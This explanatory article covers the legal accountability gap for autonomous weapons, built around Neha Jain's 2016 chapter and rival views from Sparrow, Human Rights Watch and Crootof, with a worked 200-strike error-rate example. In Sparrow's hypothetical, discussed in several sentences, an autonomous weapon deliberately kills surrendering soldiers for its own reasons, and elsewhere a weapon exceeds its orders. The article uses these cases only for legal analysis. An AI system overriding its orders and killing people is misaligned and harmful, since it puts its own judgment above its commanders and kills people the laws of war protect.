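# Neha Jain and the accountability gap for autonomous weapons

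## What the accountability gap is

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. When such a weapon causes unlawful harm, for instance by killing civilians, there may be nobody who can properly be held responsible. The weapon cannot be imprisoned, and each person who developed or used it may have lacked the knowledge or control needed to be criminally liable. Lawyers call this the accountability gap, and philosophers usually call it the responsibility gap.

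The legal scholar Neha Jain addressed the problem in a 2016 book chapter, "Autonomous weapons systems: new frameworks for individual responsibility". She is not Abhimanyu George Jain, who also writes on criminal responsibility for these weapons. She proposes several partial ways to hold the people behind the machine responsible, mostly under existing law. Existing law is still what matters because the 128 states in the UN's conventional weapons treaty failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

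### Why the weapon cannot stand trial

The definition above is close to the one that Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) adopted in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* because there was no internationally agreed one. Their description of how these weapons work also shows where the legal problem starts. Engineers and planners load the weapon in advance with target profiles, which describe a type of target in terms its sensors can detect. Once someone activates the weapon, it attacks when its sensor readings match a profile. A human operator may watch and may be able to override the weapon, but it does not need the operator's approval to fire.

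The person who deploys an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or where and when. A soldier who shoots a civilian has made a choice about that civilian, and a court can examine that choice. With an autonomous weapon there may be no such choice, only earlier and more general ones by designers, programmers, planners and commanders.

Under present law, a court could not blame the machine instead. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, genocide and other grave international crimes. Article 25 of its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, limits its jurisdiction to natural persons (human beings). In 2019, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons likewise agreed that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

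The law already treats companies as persons, and some countries prosecute them. In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, the international lawyer Spadaro (2023) accepts that weapons might one day acquire legal personality, but she doubts that punishing them would make sense. When a court fines a company or a regulator takes away its licence, the managers and others with a stake in the company feel it. Courts punish for retribution, deterrence, incapacitation or rehabilitation, and she thinks reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly serves any of these aims. She perhaps goes a little far on incapacitation, because deactivating a weapon does stop it from killing. But this doesn't hold the weapon accountable for what it did, any more than a mechanic holds a car accountable for a crash by fixing its brakes.

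### Four kinds of responsibility

"Nobody is responsible" can mean at least four different things, and the authors who argue about autonomous weapons often mean different ones.

Moral responsibility concerns whether somebody deserves blame. Philosophers usually tie it to what the person knew and could control, and courts do not decide it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow is mainly concerned with this kind of responsibility.

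Jain's subject is individual criminal liability, a narrower form of accountability. A prosecutor must prove that a particular person committed a defined crime with the required state of mind. For autonomous weapons, the crimes are mainly war crimes, which are serious violations of international humanitarian law (the laws of war).

Civil liability is a duty to pay compensation. The victims or their relatives sue, perhaps targeting the manufacturer, and the court decides who should bear the cost. Civil courts usually require less proof than criminal courts, and many legal systems impose liability for defective products regardless of fault. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch considers both civil and criminal liability.

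State responsibility falls on a country as a whole. Bo and colleagues treat it as the baseline for violations of the laws of war. A state is responsible when an act or omission breaches one of its international obligations and the conduct is attributable to it, as the conduct of its armed forces is. The general rules do not require that any official was at fault, although a particular obligation may. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof bases her proposal on state responsibility. Article 25 of the ICC treaty provides that its rules on individual criminal responsibility do not affect the responsibility of states.

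An incident can give rise to one of these kinds of responsibility without another. Suppose a unit launches an autonomous weapon without checking the target against the information it has. This may breach the duty to take precautions in attack, and the state may then be responsible for the breach. But as Bo and colleagues point out, failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under the provisions on war crimes. At most, the failure could help prove that a commander intended to hit civilians.

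Anyone arguing about the gap therefore needs to specify which kind of responsibility they mean. Even if the state can always be made to pay compensation, there may be no person to convict. Victims may also still have a claim against someone after everyone in the chain of command has been acquitted.

### Levels of fault

A war crime has a material element, roughly what the person did and what came of it, and a mental element, the state of mind that the crime requires. Lawyers also call the mental element mens rea. Most of the difficulty with autonomous weapons lies here, because the people involved will seldom have wanted the harm. National legal systems draw the lines in somewhat different places, but the usual ranking, from the gravest fault to the lightest, runs as follows:

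- Direct intent: the person aims at the result. A commander has a weapon programmed to attack civilians.
- Indirect intent, or knowledge: the person may not want the result but is practically certain that it will follow. A commander sends a weapon that cannot tell guards from kitchen staff into a barracks full of both.
- Recklessness: the person recognises a substantial risk of harm and goes ahead without justification. Civil-law countries have a neighbouring concept, *dolus eventualis*, for somebody who foresees the harm and accepts it or is reconciled to it.
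- Negligence: the person fails to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed. An operator never opens the manual, which warns that the weapon misreads vehicles in heavy rain.

Beyond negligence lies the accident that nobody could have foreseen, for which criminal law ordinarily punishes no one.

Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, which negligence does not. Knowledge differs from recklessness mostly in how likely the harm seemed. This second distinction matters a lot for autonomous weapons because their users will often know the error rate but hardly ever know that a particular error is about to happen. Even negligence may be hard to prove. Bo and colleagues note that people tend to trust automated systems too much and monitor them too little, and that an opaque design can hide a risk from the person who ought to notice it.

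The level of fault required depends on which law applies. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, covers unlawful attacks committed "wilfully". The International Committee of the Red Cross reads that word as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence.

The general rule at the ICC is stricter. Under Article 30 of its treaty, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision applies. A person intends a consequence, such as a death, if they meant to cause it or were aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

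The ICC (2014) ruled on how sure a person must be that a crime will follow in the appeal of Thomas Lubanga, whom it had convicted of conscripting and enlisting children under fifteen and using them to fight in Ituri, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Lubanga and his associates had agreed to build an army. Building an army is not in itself a crime, so the judges had to decide how closely the planners had connected their plan with the recruitment of children. The trial judges had referred to a "sufficient risk" that a crime would follow.

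The appeal judges objected to the trial judges' use of the word "risk". They reasoned that the treaty's phrase "will occur" conveys certainty, since the drafters could have written "may" or "could". Because nobody can be absolutely certain about the future, they set the standard at "virtual certainty". They added that talk of risk usually belongs to recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, which the trial judges had themselves excluded. They still rejected Lubanga's argument because, despite the loose wording, the trial judges had in substance required an awareness that the crimes would happen in the ordinary course of events, and had said that a low risk was not enough.

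On this reading, a person who knowingly takes a serious risk does not meet the general standard. Scholars dispute whether the same is true of the war crime of attacking civilians, which has its own mental element, "intentionally".

### Command responsibility

A commander can also be guilty because of what other people did. Command responsibility, or superior responsibility, is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under the superior's effective control. Legal texts word it differently, but Spadaro finds three elements common to all of them:

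1. There is a relationship of superior and subordinate. The superior must have effective control, which ICC trial judges have defined as the material ability to prevent or repress the crimes or to submit the matter to the competent authorities.
2. The superior knew that the subordinates had committed crimes or were about to, or the law treats the superior as having known.
3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes.

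For the second element, Article 28 of the ICC treaty sets different tests for military and civilian superiors. A military commander, or anyone effectively acting as one, is liable if he or she knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". A civilian superior, such as a government minister, must have known or have "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. For civilians, the prosecution must also show that the crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control.

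"Should have known" covers negligence, so a general who never asked for reports may be guilty for not asking. The civilian test is much closer to recklessness, so a minister who was just as ignorant and had received no clear warning would not be guilty.

Command responsibility attracts lawyers who worry about autonomous weapons because its test for military commanders requires far less than virtual certainty. But the liability is derivative, as Spadaro stresses. The superior answers for a subordinate's crime, so there must be both a subordinate and a crime. If the only thing under the commander that "acted" was a machine, both are in doubt.

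### An illustration: 200 strikes

In a hypothetical case, a commander approves 200 strikes by an autonomous weapon against military vehicles. Tests show that the weapon will mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one in one of every 200 strikes. During the campaign it makes that mistake and kills a family. The commander, the programmers who wrote the target profile, the officials who accepted the weapon into service and the operator who switched it on all played a part, but none of them wanted to hit civilians.

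Suppose also that the strike was unlawful, since there is no accountability gap without an unlawful harm. The deaths alone do not make it unlawful, because the laws of war permit some unintended harm to civilians and an honest mistake is not necessarily a violation.

The chance that any single strike avoids the mistake is 0.995. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that all 200 strikes avoid it is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one mistake is whatever remains:

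1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

On average, the campaign will produce one mistake (200 × 0.005). It has roughly a 37% chance of no mistakes, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more.

The commander could thus say truthfully before each strike that it would almost certainly not hit a civilian vehicle by mistake, even though at least one such mistake was more likely than not over the whole campaign. Both statements rest on the same test result, so a court's decision may depend heavily on whether it considers the single strike or the approval of all 200. The appeal judges in Lubanga's case put no percentage on virtual certainty, but the chance of at least one mistake would pass 99% only at the 919th strike.

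The 63% also assumes that mistakes are independent, which might well not hold in a real campaign. If one local make of truck looked military to the sensors, for example, mistakes would come in clusters. With the same average rate of 0.5%, the chance of completing all 200 strikes without a mistake would then be higher than 37%, but a campaign that had any mistakes would tend to have more than one.

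## Jain's answer: several partial routes to responsibility

Before writing about autonomous weapons, Jain worked on the law of perpetration, which distinguishes people who commit a crime from those who only help with it. Her CV lists a 2011 article, "The Control Theory of Perpetration in International Criminal Law", and a 2014 book, *Perpetrators and Accessories in International Criminal Law*. As the legal blog Rethinking SLIC explains, ICC judges treat a person who controls a crime as its perpetrator, even if somebody else physically carries it out. The theory suits a leader who orders a massacre from an office. Autonomous weapons raise the question of whether similar ideas still work when a machine does the killing.

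The 2016 chapter appears to be Jain's only work on autonomous weapons. Her CV, which runs to October 2020, lists no other. According to her staff profile at Northwestern Pritzker School of Law, she is now a professor there and writes on international law, human rights, citizenship and statelessness. The profile's selected publications include none on autonomous weapons.

### No single account

Criminal law generally deals with individual human beings. Jain (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, begins with situations that already strain this assumption. These are cases where a group, a company or a state acts, where a dangerous animal does the damage, or where the person who does it cannot properly be blamed, as with young children and the insane. She thinks autonomous weapons raise problems common to all of these. They are partly like weapons and partly like combatants, and what they do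 is closely connected with the actions of many people.

Jain takes her list of people who might be responsible from Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur: programmers, the people who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon and the political leaders who authorise it. The weapon may cause harm because it malfunctions, or because someone programmed it badly or deployed it in the wrong place. A rule that can hold a commander responsible for sending the weapon into a crowded town may be useless against a programmer who made a mistake three years earlier.

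Jain therefore finds "no single account of responsibility" under which all of them could be liable. But she thinks their actions might together form "a web of overlapping chains of responsibility", some criminal and others civil.

### Strong and emergent autonomy

The legal scholar John Danaher goes through Jain's argument in detail in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017). Jain distinguishes two meanings of "autonomous". In the strong sense, a machine is autonomous if it can act for reasons "internal to it" and in light of its own experience. Danaher takes such a machine to be in effect a moral agent, though perhaps not a responsible one. It might, for example, decide that terrifying a village would end a battle sooner.

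Emergent autonomy requires much less. A machine has it if its behaviour depends on sensor data, which can be unpredictable, and on probabilistic reasoning that it uses to learn and correct errors. The machine must adapt to its surroundings in ways that people struggle to predict, but it doesn't need free will or any grasp of right and wrong.

The accountability gap has a different cause in each case. A weapon with strong autonomy is another agent between the commander and the victims, much as a soldier would be. A weapon with emergent autonomy is not an agent in that sense, but the commander may have been unable to foresee what it would do.

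The weapon in the 200-strike case is closer to emergent autonomy, since it has no reasons of its own and misidentifies a vehicle. It is also more predictable than the weapons Jain calls "inherently unpredictable", because testers have measured its error rate.

### Innocent agency and indirect perpetration

For strong autonomy, Jain turns first to rules about people who commit crimes through others. Danaher gives the example of Grace, who wants to kill her husband. She mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea, which he does without knowing about the poison. The boy is innocent, and Grace is guilty of the killing under the common-law rule of innocent agency. Courts have typically applied the rule to people who exploit someone's youth, ignorance or mental illness. It would not apply if Grace had hired a killer, because he would be responsible for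 his own act.

Civil-law countries reach a similar result through indirect perpetration. In German law, the *Hintermann* (the man behind) commits the crime through somebody else, the *Vordermann* (the man in front), who carries it out. Danaher has the two terms the wrong way round. The Hintermann must dominate the Vordermann's will, either by coercing him, by exploiting his mistake or by controlling an organisation that carries out the Hintermann's orders. The Rome Statute also recognises perpetration through another person, and the ICC has accepted that this includes perpetration through control of an organisation. The reasoning, according to Rethinking SLIC, is that if one member refuses an order, the leader can be sure that another will step in.

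An autonomous weapon is like the boy if it acts for its own reasons but cannot be responsible for them. The commander who uses it to kill civilians is then in Grace's position, and is guilty if he or she intended the weapon to do what it did or knew that it would.

One difficulty is that the Rome Statute refers to crimes committed through another "person", and Rethinking SLIC concludes that a crime committed through a machine does not qualify. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the legal scholar Paola Gaeta wants to adapt the rule so that weapons can count as "unwitting intermediaries". In the plainest cases this may not matter much. A court doesn't need an innocent agent to convict someone who sets a time bomb in a market, and it could likewise convict a commander who deliberately aims an autonomous weapon at civilians. Innocent agency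 is only needed if the machine's own decision would otherwise prevent the court from attributing the deaths to the commander.

The mental element is a more serious limit. Grace knew what was in the sugar, but the commander of the 200 strikes did not want to hit the family and did not know that the weapon would, so innocent agency and indirect perpetration do not apply. That remains true even if the weapon had strong autonomy and attacked the family for reasons of its own. The 63% chance of at least one mistake also falls short of the virtual certainty that the ICC requires.

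Small changes to the facts would bring the case within these rules:

- After fifty strikes, the commander learns that the weapon attacks every minibus of a certain make, and sends it to a road full of them. The commander now knows what will happen and is guilty.
- A programmer secretly adds civilian minibuses to the target profile. The commander and the operator trust the test report and launch the weapon. The programmer has exploited their mistake, so they are the innocent agents and it doesn't matter whether the machine counts as a person.

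The programmer in the second example might raise another defence, because war crimes must take place in the context of an armed conflict. Rethinking SLIC doubts that a programmer who finished work before the war could meet this requirement. The doubt seems weaker for sabotage, where the programmer intended the killings to happen once a war had begun.

### Command responsibility

A strongly autonomous weapon might also exceed its orders. In that case the commander neither intended the crime nor knew of it, and Danaher thinks a prosecutor would probably need command responsibility instead. The weapon would take the place of the human subordinate, and the three usual elements would apply. He adds that the superior's conduct must be causally connected to the crime, and that the superior must have had control when it happened.

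Both conditions limit who could be liable. The officials who accepted the weapon into service may have had no power over it by the time of the strike, and the programmers were probably never its superiors. Even a commander who is watching may be unable to intervene. Human Rights Watch (2015) points out that communications may fail, the weapon may act too fast for anyone to stop it, and only specialists may be able to reprogram it.

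Suppose that the weapon in the 200-strike case can be a subordinate and that its attack on the family can be a crime. The commander can probably do nothing once the weapon has launched a strike, but between strikes the commander can ask for reports, suspend the campaign or order new tests. Command responsibility therefore works much better against the second mistake than against the first.

This leaves out campaigns with only one mistake, because the warning comes too late. If the errors are independent, these are about 58% of the campaigns with any mistake. A prosecutor could cite the test report as an earlier warning, but it showed only that an error was possible on any given strike, not that the weapon was about to commit a crime.

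Danaher also notes that command responsibility assumes a subordinate whose behaviour is rational and predictable enough for a commander to know about it. A strongly autonomous weapon might behave like that, but an emergently autonomous one might not.

### Why unpredictability defeats intent and knowledge

Rethinking SLIC gives the example of an emergently autonomous weapon that keeps learning as it roams, "mis-learns" one of the signs by which it recognises combatants, and attacks a group of civilians. Neither the commander who launched it nor the programmer intended the attack. They didn't know it would happen either, because the weapon acquired the error after both had finished their part.

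Commanders may also be badly placed to catch the error. According to Danaher, they and even the developers may not understand how such a weapon adapts, which makes commanders less willing and less able to second-guess it.

The 200-strike case becomes harder if the weapon learns. Suppose it updates itself every night from the day's footage and, after the 80th strike, its error rate rises unnoticed from one in 200 to one in 50. The chance of at least one mistake in the campaign is then about 94%, not 63%, and the average number of mistakes is 2.8 instead of one. The commander, who still has the old test report and doesn't know the rate has risen, would have a good defense to a charge that requires knowledge. A prosecutor would do better to ask why anyone let the weapon keep learning without retesting it.

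That question is about recklessness or negligence, which Danaher thinks a court would have to use for emergent autonomy. Command responsibility already allows for these standards, but innocent agency and indirect perpetration require the person behind the act to have intent or knowledge. Legislators or judges would have to lower the mental element for those two doctrines to apply here.

### Recklessness

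Lawyers disagree about two parts of the test for recklessness, and Danaher shows that both matter for autonomous weapons.

They disagree first about who decides whether the risk is substantial. On one view, the defendants must have recognised that the risk was substantial. On the other, they need only have recognised a risk, and the court decides how serious it was. A danger that would horrify most civilians may seem routine to a military commander, so the first view favours people who have grown used to danger.

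In the 200-strike case, the commander has read that the weapon errs once in 200 strikes and honestly considers this risk negligible. The commander is not reckless if their own opinion of the risk is decisive, but a court judging the risk over the whole campaign may well find a 63% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle substantial, even if the commander never calculated it.

The other disagreement is about how specifically the defendant must have foreseen the harm. It may be enough to foresee harm of the same general kind, such as the death of some civilians, or the defendant may have to foresee harm to a particular, identified group. The commander of the 200 strikes foresaw that the weapon might hit some civilian vehicle but had never heard of this family. If the law required specific foresight, courts would have to acquit almost anybody who approves a long campaign in advance, because they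 hardly ever know who will be on the road.

Even on the views least favourable to the commander, the prosecution would have to show that the risk was unjustified. If the only alternative was to send pilots who made the same mistake once in 50 strikes, the commander could reply that the weapon was expected to make one mistake and the pilots four. That would be a strong defence if the strikes were worth carrying out at all.

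### Negligence

In the 200-strike case, negligence could apply to a commander who never opened the test report. Where national criminal law punishes negligent killing, programmers might also be liable for testing the weapon only on military vehicles, as might officials who accepted it for use in a country whose civilian trucks it had never been tested on. The Rome Statute's negligence test would apply to the commander but not to programmers or officials who had no command over the weapon.

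A court must compare the accused with a reasonable person in the same position, and for a new kind of weapon it may have little basis for the comparison. Danaher asks whether a reasonable commander would have foreseen an unprecedented error. If foreseeing some risk is enough for guilt, almost everyone who uses an autonomous weapon is negligent, because a reasonable commander always foresees some risk from a lethal weapon.

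Danaher warns that such a low standard could discourage people from developing and using the weapons. Campaigners for a ban might welcome that, but people who expect the weapons to have benefits would object, as they would if the law treated every use of a self-driving car as careless. A narrower standard would require only reasonable precautions, such as repeating the tests or suspending the strikes after an error. A commander who took these precautions and still killed the family would not be negligent.

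### Civil liability

Jain explicitly includes civil liability in her web, although Danaher discusses only criminal liability. A second post by Rethinking SLIC sets out the main routes to civil liability. It does not mention Jain, so it shows how the civil part of such a web might work but is not evidence of her views on the details.

In a negligence claim, the victims must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. They can sue a company as well as a person, and need not prove intent. Negligence is also harder to prove when a weapon learns, because its maker may not have been able to foresee what it would learn. Rethinking SLIC reports a proposal to hold people liable for failing to design a "reasonably prudent algorithm". Even under that standard, the defendant could argue that the harm came from the data the weapon had learned from. When harm has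 several possible causes, courts sometimes make the contributors jointly liable, but Rethinking SLIC considers this untested where one contributor is a robot that nobody can sue.

Courts impose strict liability, which does not require fault, for abnormally dangerous activities such as using explosives or keeping wild animals. Jain's description of autonomous weapons as unpredictable and dangerous would support an argument for strict liability, as would her comparison with dangerous animals. The obvious objection is that an autonomous weapon may be safer than the weapon it replaces.

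Product liability, which is often strict as well, concerns defects in a product's design, manufacture or presentation. The maker may avoid liability if the weapon changed in unforeseeable ways after delivery. In some jurisdictions, a warning about possible errors may also be enough.

In the original 200-strike case, at least, the maker could hardly call the error unforeseeable, since it was in the test results. The family's relatives would still have to show that a careful maker would have built something better, or that an error rate of one in 200 was a defect. If the maker had told the army the rate, it might have a defence to a claim that it failed to warn. Strict liability would be the relatives' best chance, if a court would apply it to weapons in war. If they won, they would get money, but the judgment would not establish that anyone had committed a crime.

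### Does Jain think the gap can be closed?

Danaher describes Jain's goal as finding legal doctrines that can close the gap whatever kind of autonomy a weapon has. Jain herself is more guarded, saying only that it "may be possible" to conceive of a web of responsibility. She starts from the observation that several people are potential candidates for responsibility. The difficulty is to find a rule that fits each of them.

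Even together, these routes can leave no one criminally responsible. In the 200-strike case, the programmer might have been slightly careless, the official a little hasty and the commander somewhat too trusting, but none of them careless enough to convict. A criminal court cannot add three small faults together and find one person guilty of the total. Civil liability is worth including because civil courts have more freedom to divide damages among several defendants.

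Jain's writing fits best with the view that the gap is real but reducible. Existing law already covers people who use a weapon to commit a crime they intend or know will follow, and perhaps some commanders who ignore warnings. Lowering the mental element for perpetration would cover more people who take unjustified risks. But as Danaher reads her argument, the gap might be difficult to close even then, because of the disputes over recklessness and negligence. Neither her statement about the web nor his account commits her to the claim that someone can be convicted of every unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon.

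## Three rival answers: Sparrow, Human Rights Watch and Crootof

Jain tries to reduce the accountability gap by finding legal rules that apply to the people behind the weapon. Three earlier works draw other conclusions from the gap. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues against using autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) calls for a ban on them. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that states should pay for the harm these weapons cause. Jain's chapter came out in August 2016, three months after Crootof's article, and none of the three works cites it.

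### Sparrow: nobody can fairly take the blame

Sparrow imagines an airborne weapon that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. The weapon recognises the surrender and kills the soldiers deliberately, perhaps because it judges that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten the enemy. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom to charge when there is no pilot.

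His argument runs as follows:

1. For a war to be just, it must be possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths in it, especially civilian deaths.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills, nobody fits: not the programmers, not the commander and not the weapon itself.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

He supports the first premise mainly by appealing to respect. He thinks an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone answering for the decision, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that people will fight more brutally if courts cannot identify and prosecute war criminals. He allows for exceptions because accidents happen in every war, so a weapon fails his test only if it is "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for the casualties it causes.

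To support the second premise, he rules out the candidates for responsibility one at a time. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the people who use it anyway take on the responsibility. A weapon that learns may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He rules out the machine because punishment only makes sense for a being that can suffer. If engineers built a weapon whose suffering mattered as much as a soldier's, there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

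The commander is the most plausible candidate. Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible when an artillery shell lands off target, because the commander took that risk in giving the order to fire. The same would be true of autonomous weapons if autonomy meant only that they were hard to predict. But he thinks a truly autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and its orders influence that choice without determining it. Punishing the commander for the choice would therefore mean punishing someone who did not control it. Armies could avoid the problem by requiring a human to approve every attack, but he expects them to drop this requirement eventually, because machines react faster than people and an enemy can jam the communications link.

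Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children can decide whom to shoot, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but the children understand too little of what they are doing to be responsible for it. He writes that when child armies fought in Angola and Liberia, nobody was in control, and civilians died without anyone being responsible.

Jain also mentions children as people whom criminal law exempts from responsibility, but an adult who uses a child to commit a crime can be guilty of it under the doctrine of innocent agency. Grace, for example, is guilty of poisoning her husband although her son served the tea. Her son did exactly what she intended, whereas a child soldier may shoot people the commander never thought about. Even so, it is hard to believe that a warlord who sends armed children into a town bears no responsibility for the civilians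 they kill. The ICC convicted Lubanga of using children to fight, which is a crime regardless of whom the children shoot.

On Sparrow's account, the weapon in the 200-strike case is comparable to artillery, because it has no reasons of its own and the commander accepted its error rate. Sparrow would therefore probably hold the commander responsible for the family's deaths, although the doctrines of innocent agency and indirect perpetration would not make the commander guilty. Sparrow's gap arises only for weapons with something like Jain's strong autonomy, while Jain's can also arise from unpredictability alone.

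### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the claim that commanders lack control. He defines a commander as controlling an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur in those situations without the order. He argues that a commander can control a risk of harm in this way even without controlling the harm itself.

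The commander of the 200 strikes controls whether people in the area face a 63% risk of the weapon hitting at least one civilian vehicle by mistake, because they face it only if the commander approves the campaign. The commander does not control whether a mistake actually happens, since the same order leads to no mistake in about 37% of such campaigns.

Himmelreich thinks this control partly grounds the commander's responsibility, provided the commander had a real choice about deploying the weapon. He leaves aside what the commander must have known. He also allows that a responsible commander may not be to blame, but may owe people an explanation and perhaps an apology. An explanation and an apology are much less than a conviction, but they are close to what Sparrow thinks the relatives are entitled to. Sparrow could object that responsibility for a risk is not responsibility for a death.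 But he doesn't insist on this distinction for artillery, and it is unclear why the commander would be less responsible for the risk of using a weapon because the weapon has reasons.

### Can a legal route answer Sparrow?

Sparrow says he means both moral and legal responsibility, so Jain's legal argument bears on his. But he asks whom it would be just to hold responsible, and passing a law cannot settle that. If a parliament made commanders guilty of everything their weapons did, there would always be someone to convict, but Sparrow would object that some of those commanders had done nothing wrong.

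Jain's routes mostly avoid this objection because they depend on a person's own fault. A commander who uses a weapon to carry out a massacre deserves blame whatever reasons the weapon had, and so does one who ignores reports of earlier massacres. Sparrow goes too far when he writes that nobody can be responsible for what another agent does autonomously. An officer who orders a soldier to shoot prisoners is guilty, even though the soldier acts autonomously in obeying.

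Neither innocent agency nor command responsibility would apply to a careful commander whose weapon bombed surrendering soldiers without warning. Whether Jain can answer Sparrow therefore depends on how typical such a commander would be, which we cannot determine from one imagined bombing.

### Human Rights Watch: the case for a ban

Human Rights Watch published *Mind the Gap* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Bonnie Docherty, who worked for both, wrote and edited it with help from the clinic's students. *Mind the Gap* concedes that holding the state responsible would be relatively easy. But it argues that individuals or companies should be held responsible too, because punishment deters people and recognises that someone wronged the victims, and because international law obliges states to prosecute grave war crimes.

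Human Rights Watch reaches nearly the same result as Jain on direct criminal liability. Someone who deploys the weapon to kill civilians is guilty, but someone who did not foresee the killing probably isn't. Human Rights Watch does not discuss innocent agency or indirect perpetration, but these would change little, since they also require intent or knowledge. It also raises a problem of proof, because the programmer and the operator both in effect give the weapon orders and can blame each other. Crootof replies that courts regularly deal with such disputes.

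It is more pessimistic than Jain about command responsibility, and goes through the doctrine element by element:

- **An underlying crime.** A weapon has no mental state, so it cannot commit a crime for which the commander could answer. Under existing law, this objection is enough on its own.
- **Knowledge.** Following the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, Human Rights Watch requires the commander to have received information alarming enough to justify an inquiry. It is unclear whether one weapon's mistake is a warning about every weapon of the same model, or only about that one.
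- **Preventing or punishing.** Nobody can punish the weapon, so only prevention matters. Judges who know little about programming may hesitate to reject a commander's claim that the attack was unforeseeable.
- **Effective control.** Formal authority is not enough if the commander cannot in practice stop the attack. A commander could always refuse to deploy the weapon, but that would defeat the purpose of having it when no crime was foreseeable.

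The knowledge requirement is stricter than the ICC's "should have known" test for military commanders. But the ICC's test would help the prosecution only if judges first accepted that a machine's act can be a crime.

Human Rights Watch is especially worried about the time before a commander has had any warning. If a soldier murders someone during this period, a court can at least convict the soldier. If a weapon kills unlawfully, there may be nobody to convict, and it can do so again before anyone has a duty to stop it. Suppose that in the 200-strike case the commander launches another 20 strikes before anyone reports the first mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of a further mistake in those strikes is

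1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

The comparison with a human soldier is weaker here than it looks, however, because a pilot who honestly mistook the family's vehicle for a military one would probably not be guilty of a war crime either. On Himmelreich's definition, a responsibility gap exists only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. Sparrow's bombing clearly meets that condition, but an honest mistake may not.

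### Immunity from civil claims

Human Rights Watch presents a stronger challenge to the civil part of Jain's web. It focuses on the United States, which it considers an unusually favourable place to sue. Even there, the government is immune unless it has agreed to be sued, and it has not agreed to claims over policy choices, wartime combat or harm in a foreign country. A military contractor is also immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor did not conceal a known danger.

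In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Their heirs could not sue the US government, and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon was immune too, because the case arose from combat.

The relatives in the 200-strike case would face the same obstacles in a US court. If the maker built the weapon to the army's specifications and disclosed the error rate of one in 200, the relatives' claim would probably fail before the court considered whether the weapon was defective.

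Even if the maker had no immunity, the relatives would have to prove a defect. A court can infer one when a car's brakes fail, but not when a weapon kills a civilian, because the laws of war permit some civilian deaths and the weapon may have worked as designed. The relatives could instead argue that the design itself was defective, but US courts have found even cruise control too complicated to judge by what ordinary consumers expect. If the court weighed risks against benefits, the maker could point to the soldiers' lives the weapon saved, and there might be few similar weapons to compare it with.

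Human Rights Watch also considers no-fault compensation, under which victims need only prove that the weapon harmed them. The United States has used such a scheme for vaccine injuries. But Human Rights Watch thinks that few governments would agree to one for weapons, and that compensation without blame would not count as accountability. Jain's web could include such payments as one strand among several, but Human Rights Watch wants every strand to condemn and deter as well as compensate.

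### Does the gap justify a ban?

Human Rights Watch concludes that states should prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, by treaty and in national law. It doubts that limits on where armies may use these weapons would last. Supporters of cluster munitions argued that armies could lawfully fire them at targets in empty deserts, but even generally responsible armies later used them widely in populated areas.

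The accountability gap alone is a weak reason to prefer a ban to legal reform. States made the rules on immunity and command responsibility and could change them, and a ban would need their agreement too. Human Rights Watch has other reasons for a ban, including the danger to civilians, the risk of an arms race and a moral objection to letting machines decide whom to kill. If a ban meant using pilots who made four times as many mistakes, it would be clearer who had made each one, but more civilians would die.

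The UN talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, so the ban remains a proposal and victims still depend on existing law.

### Crootof: why criminal law should stop at recklessness

Crootof agrees that criminal law leaves a gap but doesn't want criminal law to fill it. She treats some cases as easy, such as when someone recklessly sends a weapon into a city even though it cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Her hard case is a serious violation of the laws of war in which nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She expects such cases because complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will eventually have accidents, even in industries that take safety seriously. One of her examples is the Fukushima nuclear meltdown.

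She argues that nobody is criminally liable in the hard case because war crimes require a person to act "willfully", which usually means intentionally or recklessly. Under the reading of the ICC treaty in Lubanga's appeal, some reckless people might also escape liability, which would make the gap wider than she describes.

It isn't clear whether the 200-strike case is easy or hard. Crootof would hold a person liable who foresaw "the reasonable likelihood of civilian harm" and used the weapon anyway. A 63% chance over the whole campaign could well meet that test if the risk was also unjustified. But she denies that a weapon's general unpredictability alone puts a commander on notice, since by that reasoning commanders would always be on notice that their soldiers might commit crimes. If we judge each strike separately, the family's deaths look much more like the accidents she has in mind.

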